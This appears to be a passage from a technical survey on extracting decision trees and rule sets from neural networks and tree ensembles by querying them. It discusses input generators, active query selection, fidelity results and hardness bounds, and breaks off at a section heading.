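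Arzamasov, Jochum and Böhm (2021) ran the closest later test of TREPAN's way of generating inputs in *Pedagogical Rule Extraction to Learn Interpretable Models*. They reviewed 21 earlier methods that fit readable models to a black box's answers. The inventors of only three had explicitly compared their method with another of this kind, and each time it was TREPAN.

Arzamasov and colleagues then compared ways of generating inputs on 30 datasets. Their targets were random forests and boosted trees, which also combine many trees. One generator draws each feature separately from a kernel density estimate, as TREPAN does at the root. Starting from 400 real examples, they added generated inputs to reach 100,000 and fitted a decision tree with a limited number of leaves. The resulting trees tended to be less accurate than trees fitted to the 400 real examples alone.

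This result is less favourable to generated inputs than Craven's, though the study isn't a direct replication. The targets weren't neural networks, the comparison concerns accuracy, and Arzamasov and colleagues generated all the inputs before fitting the tree instead of adding more at each node. Still, the result suggests that the telephone task was not an exception. Several generators that preserve relations between features improved both accuracy and fidelity, and trees fitted with real unlabelled inputs tended to be more accurate still.

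## What is gained by modelling the input distribution more closely?

TREPAN's queries lowered fidelity on the telephone task, apparently because TREPAN drew each feature separately and so described telephone lines that could not exist. A better input model would preserve which values occur together in the data. But a tree learner needs inputs that reach the node it is working on, and a model that produces realistic inputs may rarely produce those.

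### Why deep nodes run short of data

In 1996, the year of TREPAN, Leo Breiman and Nong Shang proposed born-again trees, which approximate an ensemble of trees rather than a network. According to *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020), the method uses the ensemble to create a dataset, then builds a single tree from that dataset that is nearly as accurate as the ensemble.

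*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) points out that the born-again method relies on rejection sampling. To sample inputs for a node, the learner draws from its model of the full input distribution and discards any input that fails a test on the path to that node. If one input in 10,000 reaches the node, collecting 1,000 samples there takes about ten million draws. A node can be this hard to reach after only four tests, if each lets through a tenth of the inputs that reach it.

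The discarded draws take computing time but may not use any queries, because the learner can check whether a draw follows the path to the node before running the target on it. If the learner instead labels one large dataset before splitting it, every draw uses a query, and a dataset of 100,000 leaves ten examples at that node.

TREPAN avoids most of this waste by drawing only values consistent with the path, which is easy when the input model treats the features as independent. Bastani and colleagues do the same with an input model that can represent dependence between features.

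### Drawing inputs inside a node

Their algorithm first fits a mixture of $K$ Gaussians (bell curves) to the training inputs. Component $j$ has a weight $\phi_j$ and, for each feature $i$, a mean $\mu_{ji}$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_{ji}$. To draw an input, the algorithm picks a component according to the weights and then draws each feature from that component's curve for the feature. The Gaussians are axis-aligned, so the features are independent within a component, but they can be dependent across the whole mixture because they are all drawn from the same component. For example, one component might describe older patients with high blood pressure and another younger patients with low blood pressure.

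Each test in the tree compares one feature with a threshold, so the path to a node defines a box, with $s_i \le x_i \le t_i$ for every feature. Where the path sets no limit, $s_i$ or $t_i$ is infinite. The algorithm multiplies each component's weight by the probability that the component gives to the box, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$w_j=\frac{\phi_j\,b_j}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\phi_k\,b_k},\qquad b_j=\prod_{i=1}^{d}\Pr\big[s_i\le \mu_{ji}+\sigma_{ji}z\le t_i\big]$$

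Here $w_j$ is the new weight, $b_j$ is the probability that a draw from component $j$ lands in the box, $d$ is the number of features and $z$ is a standard normal variable. The algorithm then picks a component using the new weights and draws each feature $i$ from that component's Gaussian, truncated to lie between $s_i$ and $t_i$. Every input lands in the box, however small the box is, and the inputs follow exactly the mixture's conditional distribution within it.

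In the example of the two thermometers that always agree, suppose the mixture has two components of equal weight, centred at $(0.25, 0.25)$ and $(0.75, 0.75)$, with a standard deviation of 0.15 for each reading. At the node $x_1>0.5$, the box has probability 0.048 under the lower component and 0.952 under the upper one. Because the old weights were equal, these probabilities are also the new weights. The algorithm therefore nearly always picks the upper component, then draws $x_1$ from the part of its distribution above 0.5 and $x_2$ from its whole distribution around 0.75. The condition on $x_1$ raises $x_2$ as well, which would not happen if TREPAN kept its root model.

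The algorithm queries the target at $n$ such inputs and uses the answers to choose a test. It measures how mixed the answers are with a weighted Gini impurity:

$$H(f,C)=\Big(1-\sum_{y}\Pr[f(x)=y\mid C]^2\Big)\Pr[C]$$

$C$ stands for the conditions on the path. The first factor is 0 if the target gives the same answer throughout the node and 0.5 if two answers are equally common. The second factor is the share of inputs that reach the node. The gain of a test is the value of $H$ at the node minus the sum of its values at the two branches, and the algorithm always splits the leaf with the highest gain next. It uses the training data only to fit the mixture, and uses the generated inputs to choose the tests and the leaves' outputs.

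### How much fidelity improved

Bastani and colleagues compared their trees with those that CART, a standard tree learner, fitted to the training inputs relabelled by the target. *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017), a shorter workshop paper, limited both kinds of tree to 31 nodes and added a task on the origin of wines. The table shows the tasks in which the target was a neural network. The F1 score combines the fraction of the tree's positives that the network also labels positive with the fraction of the network's positives that the tree also labels positive. For numerical outputs, the measure is the mean squared difference between the tree's outputs and the network's, so lower is better.

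| Task | Measure | Tree from mixture samples | CART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | F1 | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| Dermatology | F1 | 0.997 | 0.964 |
| Prostate cancer | F1 | 0.842 | 0.820 |
| Wine origin | F1 | 0.913 | 0.905 |
| Car fuel economy | Squared gap | 2.37 | 2.59 |
| Student grades | Squared gap | 4.27 | 5.10 |

The new trees did better in every comparison, including those with random forests as targets, but several of the gains are small. The breast cancer dataset has only 569 examples, and the scores are reported without margins of error, so a difference of 0.007 means little by itself. The consistency of the gains across comparisons is better evidence.

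A small gain in fidelity can lead to a large gain in performance. On cart-pole, a task in which a controller balances a pole on a moving cart, the tree built from mixture samples matched the controller on 86.8% of test states and the CART tree matched it on 83.8%. When the trees controlled the cart, the tree built from mixture samples earned a reward of 190.0 and the CART tree earned 35.6, compared with 200.0 for the original controller.

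Bastani and colleagues also compared their algorithm with born-again trees on cart-pole and on a random forest that predicts diabetes risk. Their own trees were more faithful at every size they tried. Both methods used the same Gaussian mixture, so this comparison isolates the benefit of sampling inside the node, while the comparison with CART shows the benefit of having generated inputs at all. Neither shows whether a mixture is a better input model than a cruder one. There is reason to doubt that it is for the diabetes data, because each component needs 384 means and 384 standard deviations and the training set has 404 patients.

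Arzamasov and colleagues compared input models, using ensembles of trees as targets. The axis-aligned mixture was not among those that reliably improved the surrogates. In one test, they used 400 real examples and generated more to find a single rule that picks out a group rich in one class. The rule's quality score was 8.9 without generated inputs, 8.4 with features drawn separately and 7.6 with the mixture. It rose to 9.1 with a much simpler method, which picks a real example and adds a little noise to all its features at once. Because the values come from the same example, they stay roughly consistent with one another. For decision trees, this method closed 20–60% of the gap in accuracy between the target and a tree fitted to the real data alone. SMOTE, which places new inputs between a real example and one of its near neighbours, was also successful.

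The more elaborate model did not match the input distribution more closely here. A mixture summarizes the whole dataset with a limited number of curves, so an input typical of one curve may be far from any real example.

### What the convergence theorem proves

Bastani and colleagues prove that their tree converges as the number of samples grows, but it converges to another tree. They define the exact greedy tree $T^*$ as the one their procedure would build if it knew every probability under the input model $P$, as it would with unlimited samples. Let $\hat T$ be the tree built from $n$ samples per node. For any $\varepsilon>0$ and $\delta>0$, there is an $n$ such that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

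$$\Pr_{x\sim P}[\hat T(x)=T^*(x)]\ge 1-\varepsilon.$$

The proof assumes that $P$ has a continuous, bounded density and a bounded range, which truncating the Gaussians would ensure. It also assumes that each node has a single best test and each leaf has a single most common class.

The target network $f$ appears in the theorem only through $T^*$, and $T^*$ may be a poor match for it. In the thermometer example, a tree with only one test can agree with the network on at most 75% of the square, however many samples are used. Choosing tests greedily can also make the match worse. Suppose a network outputs yes when exactly one of two independent readings is above 0.5, and each reading is above 0.5 half the time. No single test has any gain at the root, so the algorithm stops with one leaf that is right half the time, although a tree with three tests would always be right.

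The theorem also concerns agreement under $P$, the fitted mixture, not under the distribution of real inputs. It does not give a value for $n$.

For tree ensembles, the algorithm of Vidal and colleagues goes further and finds the smallest single tree that matches the ensemble on every input. It can do this because the trees' thresholds divide the input space into a finite number of boxes, and the ensemble's output is constant inside each. The number of boxes grows quickly (ten features with nine thresholds each give ten billion), and even checking that a given tree is equivalent to the ensemble is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Vidal and colleagues write that such an exact match is typically unattainable for neural networks.

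### How many samples it takes to get the same tree twice

To test whether the extracted trees are stable in practice, Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the diabetes forest and compared them in pairs. They counted two nodes in the same position as a match if they had the same feature and threshold. As before, the born-again method used the same mixture.

| Samples | Matching nodes, Bastani and colleagues | Matching nodes, born-again trees |
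|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| 20,000 | 0.67 | 0.25 |

Using ten times as many samples barely helped the born-again trees. It helped the other trees more, but a third of their nodes still differed even though the forest and the input model stayed the same.

Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, explain why. When two tests have nearly the same gain, chance differences between samples decide which one wins. Their method adds noise to real examples that reach the node, queries a random forest at the results, and estimates the probability $p$ that a fresh sample would favour a rival test. If $p$ is above the accepted risk $\alpha$, it increases the sample from $n$ to

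$$n'=n\left(\frac{z_\alpha}{z_p}\right)^2,$$

where $z_p$ is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $p$. With 1,000 samples, $p=0.30$ and $\alpha=0.05$, the formula asks for about 9,800 samples. If the tests are closer and $p=0.45$, it asks for about 171,000.

In a simulation with five features, Zhou and colleagues extracted 100 trees from one forest, and all had the same structure only when they allowed a million samples per node. On a depression questionnaire with 836 patients and 88 questions, a single split could reach the limit of 500,000 samples, and 86 of 100 trees had the same structure. The follow-up *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation* (2022) extends the method to other kinds of surrogate and concludes that very complex ones require too many samples to be computationally feasible.

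High fidelity requires far fewer samples. In the simulation, raising the limit from 10,000 to a million samples barely changed the trees' agreement with the forest, which averaged 95%. Many different trees were about equally faithful, so a tree's high fidelity doesn't justify reading much into its particular tests.

### Copulas, GANs and diffusion models

Newer generators can represent dependence between features that a few Gaussians would miss. *GEAR* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used four of them to query tabular foundation models, which are large pretrained networks that classify a new row from a table of labelled examples. The simplest was a copula, which models each feature separately and then joins them with a simple dependence structure. The others were CTGAN, which trains one network to produce rows that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones; TabDiff, a diffusion model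 trained to turn noise into rows; and TabPFGen, which builds on a tabular foundation model.

Qin and colleagues wanted models that need little compute to run, so they used small neural networks and boosted trees as surrogates, neither of which a person could read. They scored these surrogates against the true labels using AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about readable surrogates and fidelity.

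They generated between 1 and 40 inputs for every real row. With TabPFGen on two-class tasks, increasing this number from 1 to 10 raised the AUC of a small network by 0.98 points, and increasing it from 10 to 40 added only 0.29. The gains levelled off at different points for different generators. For two of the three targets, networks trained only on queries from the copula often scored lower than networks trained on the real rows labelled with the target's outputs, even with the most queries.

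Their theory gives the same picture. In their condition for generated queries to beat real data, the cost of using a generator is

$$B\cdot\mathrm{TV}(P_X,Q_X)+\frac{2C}{\sqrt{M}},$$

where $M$ is the number of queries and $B$ and $C$ are constants. $\mathrm{TV}$, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the real distribution $P_X$ and the generator's distribution $Q_X$ assign to the same set of inputs. Four times as many queries halve the second term and leave the first unchanged. An unrealistic generator thus sets a limit that more queries can't remove.

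Qin and colleagues reduce the damage by continuing the training on real rows. This mattered most for boosted trees, which are closer to a readable surrogate than neural networks are. On two-class tasks with TabPFN as the target, XGBoost models trained only on generated queries scored 2.71 points below models trained on the real labels. After further training on real rows, they scored 1.38 points above that baseline, slightly better than the 1.14-point gain from using only real rows with the target's outputs.

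### The cost of ignoring the distribution

In *NeuroRule*, Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026) tested the opposite approach. They evolved sets of if-then rules to imitate networks trained on three medical datasets, using either the real inputs or the same number of random ones drawn uniformly from each feature's range. They trained each network on the middle 80%, 90% or 95% of the data and kept the extreme cases for testing.

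Random inputs lowered the rules' accuracy on ordinary cases in all nine comparisons, by 3.8 percentage points on average. On the extreme cases, accuracy fell in eight comparisons and stayed the same in one, with an average drop of 2.3 points. Kodavanti and colleagues suggest that the networks are inaccurate where training data were sparse, and that the random inputs made the rules copy those errors.

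If so, the rules may have become more faithful to the network as they became less accurate. On the extreme breast cancer cases, a network trained on the middle 80% was right 75.9% of the time. Rules from real inputs were right 90.9% of the time and rules from random inputs 86.7%, which is closer to the network's accuracy. But similar accuracy doesn't prove that the rules and the network make the same mistakes, and Kodavanti and colleagues did not report fidelity on these cases. They also used no more random inputs than real ones, although a network can label many more with little computation.

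### Realistic queries and informative queries

A closer input model wastes fewer queries on impossible inputs, but it also finds fewer of the places where surrogate and network disagree. The table shows how quickly this happens in the thermometer example, where the network outputs yes when the readings add up to more than 1 and the surrogate is the single test $x_1>0.5$. It compares independent readings with the two-component mixture from above and with a mixture of ten narrower components (standard deviation 0.03) spaced evenly along the diagonal.

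| Input model | Queries with readings more than 0.1 apart | Disagreements per 1,000 queries | Queries per million with $x_1>0.8$ and $x_2<0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent readings | 81% | 250 | 20,000 |
| Two components | 64% | 46 | 11 |
| Ten components | 2% | 9 | practically none |

The ten-component model is the best of the three while the thermometers agree. But if the second thermometer fails and reads close to 0 while the first reads 0.9, only the independent model would have produced many queries like that. The two-component model produces a few because its curves are wide, not because of anything in the data about how thermometers fail.

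The total variation distance puts a number on this. If a surrogate has fidelity $F_Q$ on the generator's distribution $Q$, then its fidelity on any other distribution $P'$ satisfies

$$F_{P'}\ge F_Q-\mathrm{TV}(P',Q).$$

If the distance is 0.1, a surrogate that matches the network on 98% of generated inputs must match it on at least 88% of real inputs. When the inputs shift, the distance between $P'$ and $Q$ usually grows, and fitting the generator more closely to the old data does not prevent this. Once the two distributions have no inputs in common, the distance is 1 and the inequality guarantees nothing.

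A surrogate fitted near the data can still point to possible failures elsewhere. The tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted from the cart-pole controller tested the cart's position, which should not affect how to balance the pole. They suggest that position and velocity were highly correlated because every simulation started from a similar place, so the controller could use either one. They concluded that it might fail if the starting position changed substantially. Checking this requires querying the controller from those new positions, which an input distribution fitted to the old runs would seldom generate.

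## Can the surrogate choose its own most useful queries?

In the thermometer example, queries drawn from the most realistic input model revealed only nine disagreements per 1,000. Active sampling searches for disagreements more directly, using the answers so far to pick the next query. In the best case, ten well-chosen queries replace a thousand random ones, but only if some available surrogate can match the network exactly. The further the best available surrogate is from an exact match, the fewer queries careful selection saves.

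### One round of each method

The thermometer network outputs yes when the two readings add up to more than 1. Suppose the learner is fitting a tree with a single test and has eight answers from the network: no at (0.1, 0.1), (0.2, 0.2), (0.4, 0.4), (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9), and yes at (0.6, 0.6), (0.8, 0.8) and (0.9, 0.9). The tests $x_1>0.5$ and $x_2>0.5$ each get seven of the eight right, and no single test does better. The learner picks $x_1>0.5$.

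Uncertainty sampling queries the input on which the surrogate is least confident. The simplest score is

$$u(x)=1-\max_y P(y\mid x),$$

where a tree estimates $P(y\mid x)$ as the share of answers at the leaf that belong to class $y$. The leaf for $x_1\le 0.5$ holds four answers, all no, so its score is 0. The other leaf holds three yes answers and one no, so every input there scores 0.25. The next query can therefore be any input with $x_1>0.5$, and it has a 25% chance of exposing a disagreement. A uniform draw from the whole square would have the same chance. The first leaf gets no queries at all, although the tree is wrong on a quarter of it too.

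Query by committee uses several surrogates that fit the answers about equally well, and queries the input on which their votes are most evenly split. Nguyen, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *REALITrees*, score an input by its weighted vote entropy:

$$v(x)=-\sum_y P(y\mid x)\log P(y\mid x),\qquad P(y\mid x)=\sum_h w_h\,\mathbb{1}[h(x)=y]$$

The weights $w_h$ add up to 1 and are larger for trees that fit better. Here the committee consists of $x_1>0.5$ and $x_2>0.5$ with equal weights. The two trees differ on half the square, and every input there gets the highest score. The network disagrees with $x_1>0.5$ on half of those inputs, so the chance of exposing a disagreement rises to 50%.

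Direct search for disagreement compares the surrogate $g$ with the network $f$. The score is 1 if $g(x)\ne f(x)$ and 0 otherwise, but the learner must query the network to compute it. If the network also returns a number, that number can guide the search. At (0.7, 0.5) the network's ReLU unit outputs 0.2, and at (0.7, 0.4) it outputs 0.1. Because the output fell, the search lowers $x_2$ further, to 0.2. The output there is zero, so the network's answer is no while the tree's is still yes. This search took three queries.

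All three methods distort the sample, so the learner can't estimate fidelity by counting matches on the queries. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008) corrects for this by querying each input with a known probability $p$ and weighting its answer by $1/p$. Suppose the learner draws 1,000 uniform inputs, queries all 500 on which the committee splits, and queries a tenth of the rest. The tree matches the network on 250 of the first 500 queries and on all 50 of the others, so the raw count is 300 out of 550, or 55%. Counting each of those 50 answers ten times gives 750 matches out of 1,000, which corrects the estimate to 75%.

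### Ten queries instead of a thousand

Active sampling helps most when the learner only has to find a single threshold. Suppose the network outputs yes when one feature, between 0 and 1, exceeds an unknown value. The learner queries 0.5, then 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the answer, and each further query halves the interval that contains the threshold. Reaching a width of $\varepsilon$ takes about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ queries. With $n$ random queries, the nearest ones on either side of the threshold are typically about $1/n$ away, so the same precision takes about $1/\varepsilon$ random queries. For $\varepsilon=10^{-3}$, that is about 10 queries instead of 1,000, and for $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$, about 20 instead of a million.

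With two features, the saving can depend on being able to create new inputs. In *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, Wang and Dughmi (2026) consider linear rules and a pool of inputs on a convex curve. A straight line can separate any one of these inputs from all the others, so a learner restricted to the pool may have to check them one by one. A learner that can also query inputs off the curve can locate the line by repeated halving, and again needs only on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ queries.

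Trees lose this advantage as soon as they can test the same feature twice. With two tests, a tree can output yes for values between 0.400 and 0.401 and no for all others. Until a query lands in that interval, every answer is no, and each one rules out only a few of the possible positions. Wang and Dughmi show that learning an interval takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ queries in the worst case, even if the learner can query any input. Once the learner has a single yes example, it can find both ends quickly by binary search. Training data are therefore valuable as starting points even when the learner can choose its queries freely.

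Soltani Moakhar, Laoaron and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees*, give the first bounds on how many answers a learner needs to fit a tree actively. The bounds depend on the disagreement coefficient. For a tree $h$ and a dataset of $n$ inputs, let $B(h,r)$ be the set of trees that differ from $h$ on at most a share $r$ of the inputs, and let $\mathrm{DIS}$ be the inputs on which at least two trees in that set differ. The coefficient is

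$$\theta_h=\sup_{r>0}\frac{|\mathrm{DIS}(B(h,r))|}{r\,n}.$$

A learner that has come close to the best tree has few inputs left to ask about if the disagreement coefficient is small. If the coefficient is large, the remaining candidate trees still disagree on most inputs, however close the learner gets.

For trees of depth $d$, the coefficient grows no faster than $(\ln n)^d$ if the inputs fill a regular grid and no path tests a feature twice. Without those conditions it can be very large. A dataset in which all features are always equal, like the thermometers, shows why the grid condition is needed. A tree can isolate any one reading $t$ with the tests $x_1\ge t$ and $x_2\le t$. Trees that differ from "always no" on a single input therefore put all $n$ inputs in dispute, so the coefficient is at least $n$.

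Even under the favourable conditions, the bound is too large to be a practical limit on queries. It includes the factor $(\ln n)^{2d+2}$, which for depth three and a million inputs is about 1.3 billion, before any constants. Querying the whole dataset would take only a million queries. The result shows that the number of queries eventually grows much more slowly than the dataset, but it doesn't show that anyone would save queries at ordinary dataset sizes.

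### When no small tree matches the network

A tree with one test can match the thermometer network on at most 75% of the square. In the example above, the committee sends every query to the two quarters of the square where $x_1>0.5$ and $x_2>0.5$ disagree. Each tree is right on half of those inputs, so neither stays more accurate for long, and the next query goes to the same region. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) calls this common tendency of active learners "noise-seeking". These queries would be useful if the tree could grow, because its next tests belong there, but most are wasted on a tree that has reached its size limit.

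Lower bounds show that no selection rule can avoid the problem entirely. Let $\eta$ be the lowest disagreement rate that any surrogate of the allowed type can achieve, and let $\varepsilon$ be the extra disagreement the learner will accept. Kääriäinen proved in *Active Learning in the Non-Realizable Case* (2006) that the learner needs on the order of $\eta^2/\varepsilon^2$ queries in the worst case. Beygelzimer and colleagues raised this to $V\eta^2/\varepsilon^2$, where $V$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that surrogates of this type can label in every possible way. The corresponding bound for random inputs is $V\eta/\varepsilon^2$. The table compares the last two bounds for $\varepsilon=0.01$, in multiples of $V$ and without constants.

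| Lowest achievable disagreement | Random inputs | Chosen inputs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 4 | 50 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 25% | 2,500 | 625 | 4 |

*Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) presents an algorithm whose leading term improves on random sampling by a factor of this order. The first row overstates the benefit of active sampling, because the formula omits smaller terms that matter when the leading one is so low. Still, selecting queries helps a lot when a small tree can nearly match the network, and much less when it can't.

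The formula is complicated to apply to networks because the proof by Beygelzimer and colleagues relies on inputs whose answers vary at random when the learner repeats the query, whereas a network always gives the same answer. *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention* (Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy, 2021) points out that Kääriäinen also covered the case where answers are fixed. If no surrogate of the allowed type matches the network, the number of queries can still grow as $1/\varepsilon^2$, even with only two surrogates to choose between.

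Suppose two surrogates disagree throughout a region where the network's yes and no answers alternate so finely that one surrogate is right on 51% of inputs and the other on 49%. Picking the better one requires estimating a proportion. The standard error after $n$ answers is about $0.5/\sqrt n$, which is one percentage point after 2,500 answers and half a point after 10,000. Choosing queries carefully within the region doesn't help if no answer there predicts any other.

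*A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (2023) still achieves binary search's rapid savings in queries for thresholds if the accepted error is at least a constant multiple of $\eta$. This isn't much use for a tree whose best possible disagreement with the network is 10%, because a surrogate that disagrees several times as often is a poor one.

Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy's more attractive solution is to let the surrogate abstain. If an abstention is penalized slightly less than a random guess, say as 0.49 of an error, the number of queries needed to learn a threshold falls to the order of $\log^2(1/\varepsilon)$, even when no threshold matches the target. In a readable surrogate, a leaf could output "consult the network" where neither class is reliable. Craven suggested a third class, "either", for the elevator controller's close calls, which has a similar effect and also shows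 readers where not to trust the tree.

### Testing committees of trees

Nguyen and colleagues ran an experiment that separates the two situations. Their committee contains every tree whose error, plus a small penalty per leaf, is within a set factor of the best tree's. They compared it with committees drawn from random forests, whose trees differ because each is trained on a random part of the data. The inputs had 20 yes-or-no features. Some labels followed a rule that suits a small tree, "exactly one of the first two features is true", and the rest followed a linear rule over all the features.

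When a quarter of the labels came from the linear rule, the committee of near-optimal trees was more accurate than the forests. When all the labels came from it, every committee of trees did worse than random sampling, although the near-optimal trees still beat the forests. This second case is close to fitting a tree to a very small network, because a single unit followed by a threshold computes a linear rule. The labels contained no noise, so the poor results came from the trees' inability to represent the rule.

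On 20 real datasets, the new committee often needed less than half as many labels as random sampling to reach 70% of the possible gain in accuracy. The forests were less dependable and sometimes needed more than twice as many labels as random sampling. The labels came from the datasets, not from a network, and the measure was accuracy, so the results are only indirect evidence about fidelity. Still, they suggest checking an active method against random queries before relying on it.

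### Querying to decide between two edits

Lu and Ester (2019), in *An Active Approach for Model Interpretation*, used a network as the target. Their algorithm, Active Decision Set Induction, builds a decision set, which is an unordered collection of if-then rules that outputs yes when at least one rule applies. It looks for the set $S$ with the highest value of

$$Q(S)=\text{fidelity}(S)-0.01\times\text{number of rules},$$

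so an extra rule must raise fidelity by at least one percentage point. The search starts with no rules. At each step it considers adding or removing a rule, or adding, removing or changing a condition, and it usually makes the edit with the highest estimated $Q$. Now and then it makes a random edit to avoid getting stuck.

The estimate for an edit $a$ may rest on few inputs, so the algorithm puts an interval around it:

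$$\hat Q(a)\pm\beta\sqrt{\frac{\rho_0}{\rho(r_a)}}$$

Here $r_a$ is the rule that the edit adds, removes or changes, $\rho(r_a)$ is the number of inputs that satisfy the rule divided by the volume of input space it covers, and $\rho_0$ is the density of the original data over the whole space. The constant $\beta$ sets how cautious the algorithm is. At each step, the algorithm compares two edits: the one with the best estimate and, among the rest, the one with the highest upper limit. It queries one new input for each and repeats this until the first edit's lower limit exceeds the second's upper limit.

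For example, let $\beta=0.02$. Edit A has an estimate of 0.80 and average density, so its interval runs from 0.78 to 0.82. Edit B has an estimate of 0.79 and a quarter of the average density, so its interval runs from 0.75 to 0.83. The intervals overlap, so the algorithm makes queries for both edits. If the estimates stay the same and the two densities end up equal, the intervals separate only when both densities exceed 16 times the average. Close decisions therefore take most of the queries, even though a wrong choice between A and B would make a difference of only 0.01. The interval widths also depend on density alone, so the intervals have no stated probability of containing the true values.

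The algorithm makes an input that satisfies a rule by taking an existing input that doesn't and changing only the features the rule mentions. For a rule about people aged 30 to 40, it might take the record of a 55-year-old and change the age to 34. It makes a pool of such inputs, measures how far each is from the nearest input that already satisfies the rule, and queries the one with the greatest distance. Lu and Ester had first tried sampling inputs uniformly, which did not work well, and then sampling from an estimated input distribution, which helped only slightly.

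The experiment used the Adult census dataset, with a five-layer network as the target and a tenth of the 48,842 records held out. The table compares three versions of the algorithm.

| Generated inputs | Fidelity | F1 score | Rules | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.884 | 0.690 | 29 | 2.4 |
| Added before the search | 0.895 | 0.735 | 28 | 2.9 |
| Chosen during the search | 0.897 | 0.741 | 24 | 4.4 |

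The second and third versions used the same number of generated inputs. Extra inputs raised fidelity by 1.1 percentage points, and choosing them during the search added another 0.2, or about ten held-out records. With one dataset and one split, that 0.2-point difference could easily be chance. The gain in readability is also doubtful. The active version has the fewest rules, but they contain 105 conditions, compared with 70 in the version without generated inputs.

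Lu and Ester also acknowledge that the algorithm estimates fidelity partly on its own generated inputs, which cluster around the rules it has considered and so can bias the estimate. The importance weights described earlier would correct this bias if the probability of generating each input were known, but picking the farthest candidate from a pool makes that probability hard to calculate.

### Sending more queries where the function is harder

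Besides choosing individual inputs, the learner can divide its query budget among regions of the input space in advance. *Turaco* (Renda, Ding and Carbin, 2023) does this in the reverse setting, where the surrogate is a neural network that imitates an ordinary program. The program's if-statements divide its inputs by the path they follow through the code, and *Turaco* fits a separate network to each path.

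Their analysis starts from a bound under which the error on path $i$ falls as $c_i/\sqrt{n_i}$, where $n_i$ is the number of samples and $c_i$ reflects how hard the path is to learn. If a share $p_i$ of inputs follows the path, the total error is $\sum_i p_i c_i/\sqrt{n_i}$. For a fixed total number of samples, this is lowest when

$$n_i\propto (p_i c_i)^{2/3},\qquad c_i=\sqrt{\zeta_i+\log(1/\delta_i)}.$$

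The complexity $\zeta_i$ comes from an automatic analysis of the code, and $\delta_i$ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. One test program computes the brightness of a point from the height of the sun. Half the inputs fall at night, 10% at twilight and 40% in daytime, when the formula is more complicated. The rule assigns 37% of the samples to night, 14% to twilight and 49% to day. The average error was 15% lower than when each path was sampled in proportion to its frequency.

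The average reduction was about 5% across six programs, and between 17% and 44% for a larger graphics renderer. The method fails when its estimate of complexity is wrong. In one constructed program, 93% of the samples went to a path that looked very complicated but simplified to doubling a number, and the overall error rose by 491%.

Another problem with using the formula for a readable surrogate of a network is that it assumes error keeps falling as samples accumulate, whereas a tree with a fixed number of tests eventually stops improving. A learner that gave the hardest regions the most queries would then waste them where more samples no longer improve the tree. A better rule would allocate queries by expected improvement, which may be largest in a region of moderate difficulty. The linear regions of a ReLU network are the natural counterpart of program paths, but there are usually far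 too many to allocate queries to each one separately.

### Finding a small tree can be hard even with every answer

In the theory that Angluin developed in the 1980s, a learner makes a membership query by choosing an input and getting back its class. A trained network can answer such queries, and they can make a hard problem easy. Suppose a network takes 50 true-or-false features and outputs yes when at least one feature in an unknown subset is true. Fifty queries, each with a single true feature, reveal the subset exactly. *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard* (Koch, Strassle and Tan, 2023) uses a function of this kind to show why older proofs of hardness, which assumed random examples, don't apply to a learner with queries.

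Kushilevitz and Mansour showed in 1993 that queries allow a learner to imitate any small decision tree efficiently on uniformly distributed inputs, if the result doesn't have to be a tree. They write the function as a weighted sum of parities, each of which depends only on whether the number of true features in a particular subset is odd or even. For a tree with $s$ leaves, the absolute values of the weights add up to at most $s$, so $s^2/\varepsilon$ parities are enough to keep disagreement below $\varepsilon$. Queries help the learner find the large weights without trying all $2^n$ parities of $n$ features. For 16 leaves and 10% disagreement, the limit is 2,560 parities, so a faithful surrogate could still be impossible to read.

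Finding a small tree remains hard even with queries. Koch and colleagues prove that finding a tree no larger than the smallest exact match is NP-hard, even if the learner can query any input and the tree may disagree with the target on a small constant share of inputs. They build a function from a graph, a set of points joined by edges. Each input marks some of the points, and the output is yes if the marked points are exactly the two ends of one edge. An amplified version of this function has a small tree only if a small set of points touches every edge, so finding the smallest tree would also solve the problem of finding such a set, which is known to be hard.

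The hardness result holds even if the learner has a complete description of the function and the input distribution, so the obstacle is computation, and a larger query budget would not help. *Superconstant Inapproximability of Decision Tree Learning* (2024) extends the result to learners that may return a tree several times larger than necessary. Both results are worst-case and depend on the distribution. For uniform inputs, Koch and colleagues cite an algorithm by Blanc and others that finds a small tree in almost polynomial time. TREPAN and similar methods avoid the problem by choosing tests greedily, so they do not guarantee the smallest possible tree.

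*Approximate Optimal Active Learning of Decision Trees* (2025) encodes the possible trees as solutions of a logical formula and chooses queries using estimates of the number of solutions. If every query halved the number of remaining trees, 20 queries would single out one tree in a million. But the method assumes that the black box is itself a decision tree, so that at least one candidate always fits. If the black box is a neural network, there may be no candidate that fits.

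*Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) presents an algorithm that reads the network's internal values as well as querying it. It extracts a tree in polynomial time if the network encodes the tree's intermediate steps in a linear form that the algorithm can detect. *Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) adapts the idea to algorithms that repeat a local step across a graph, because flattening all the repetitions into one tree could make the required computation grow exponentially. Both methods rely on an assumption about the network's internals that queries alone can't confirm.

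### Answers that may not be worth matching

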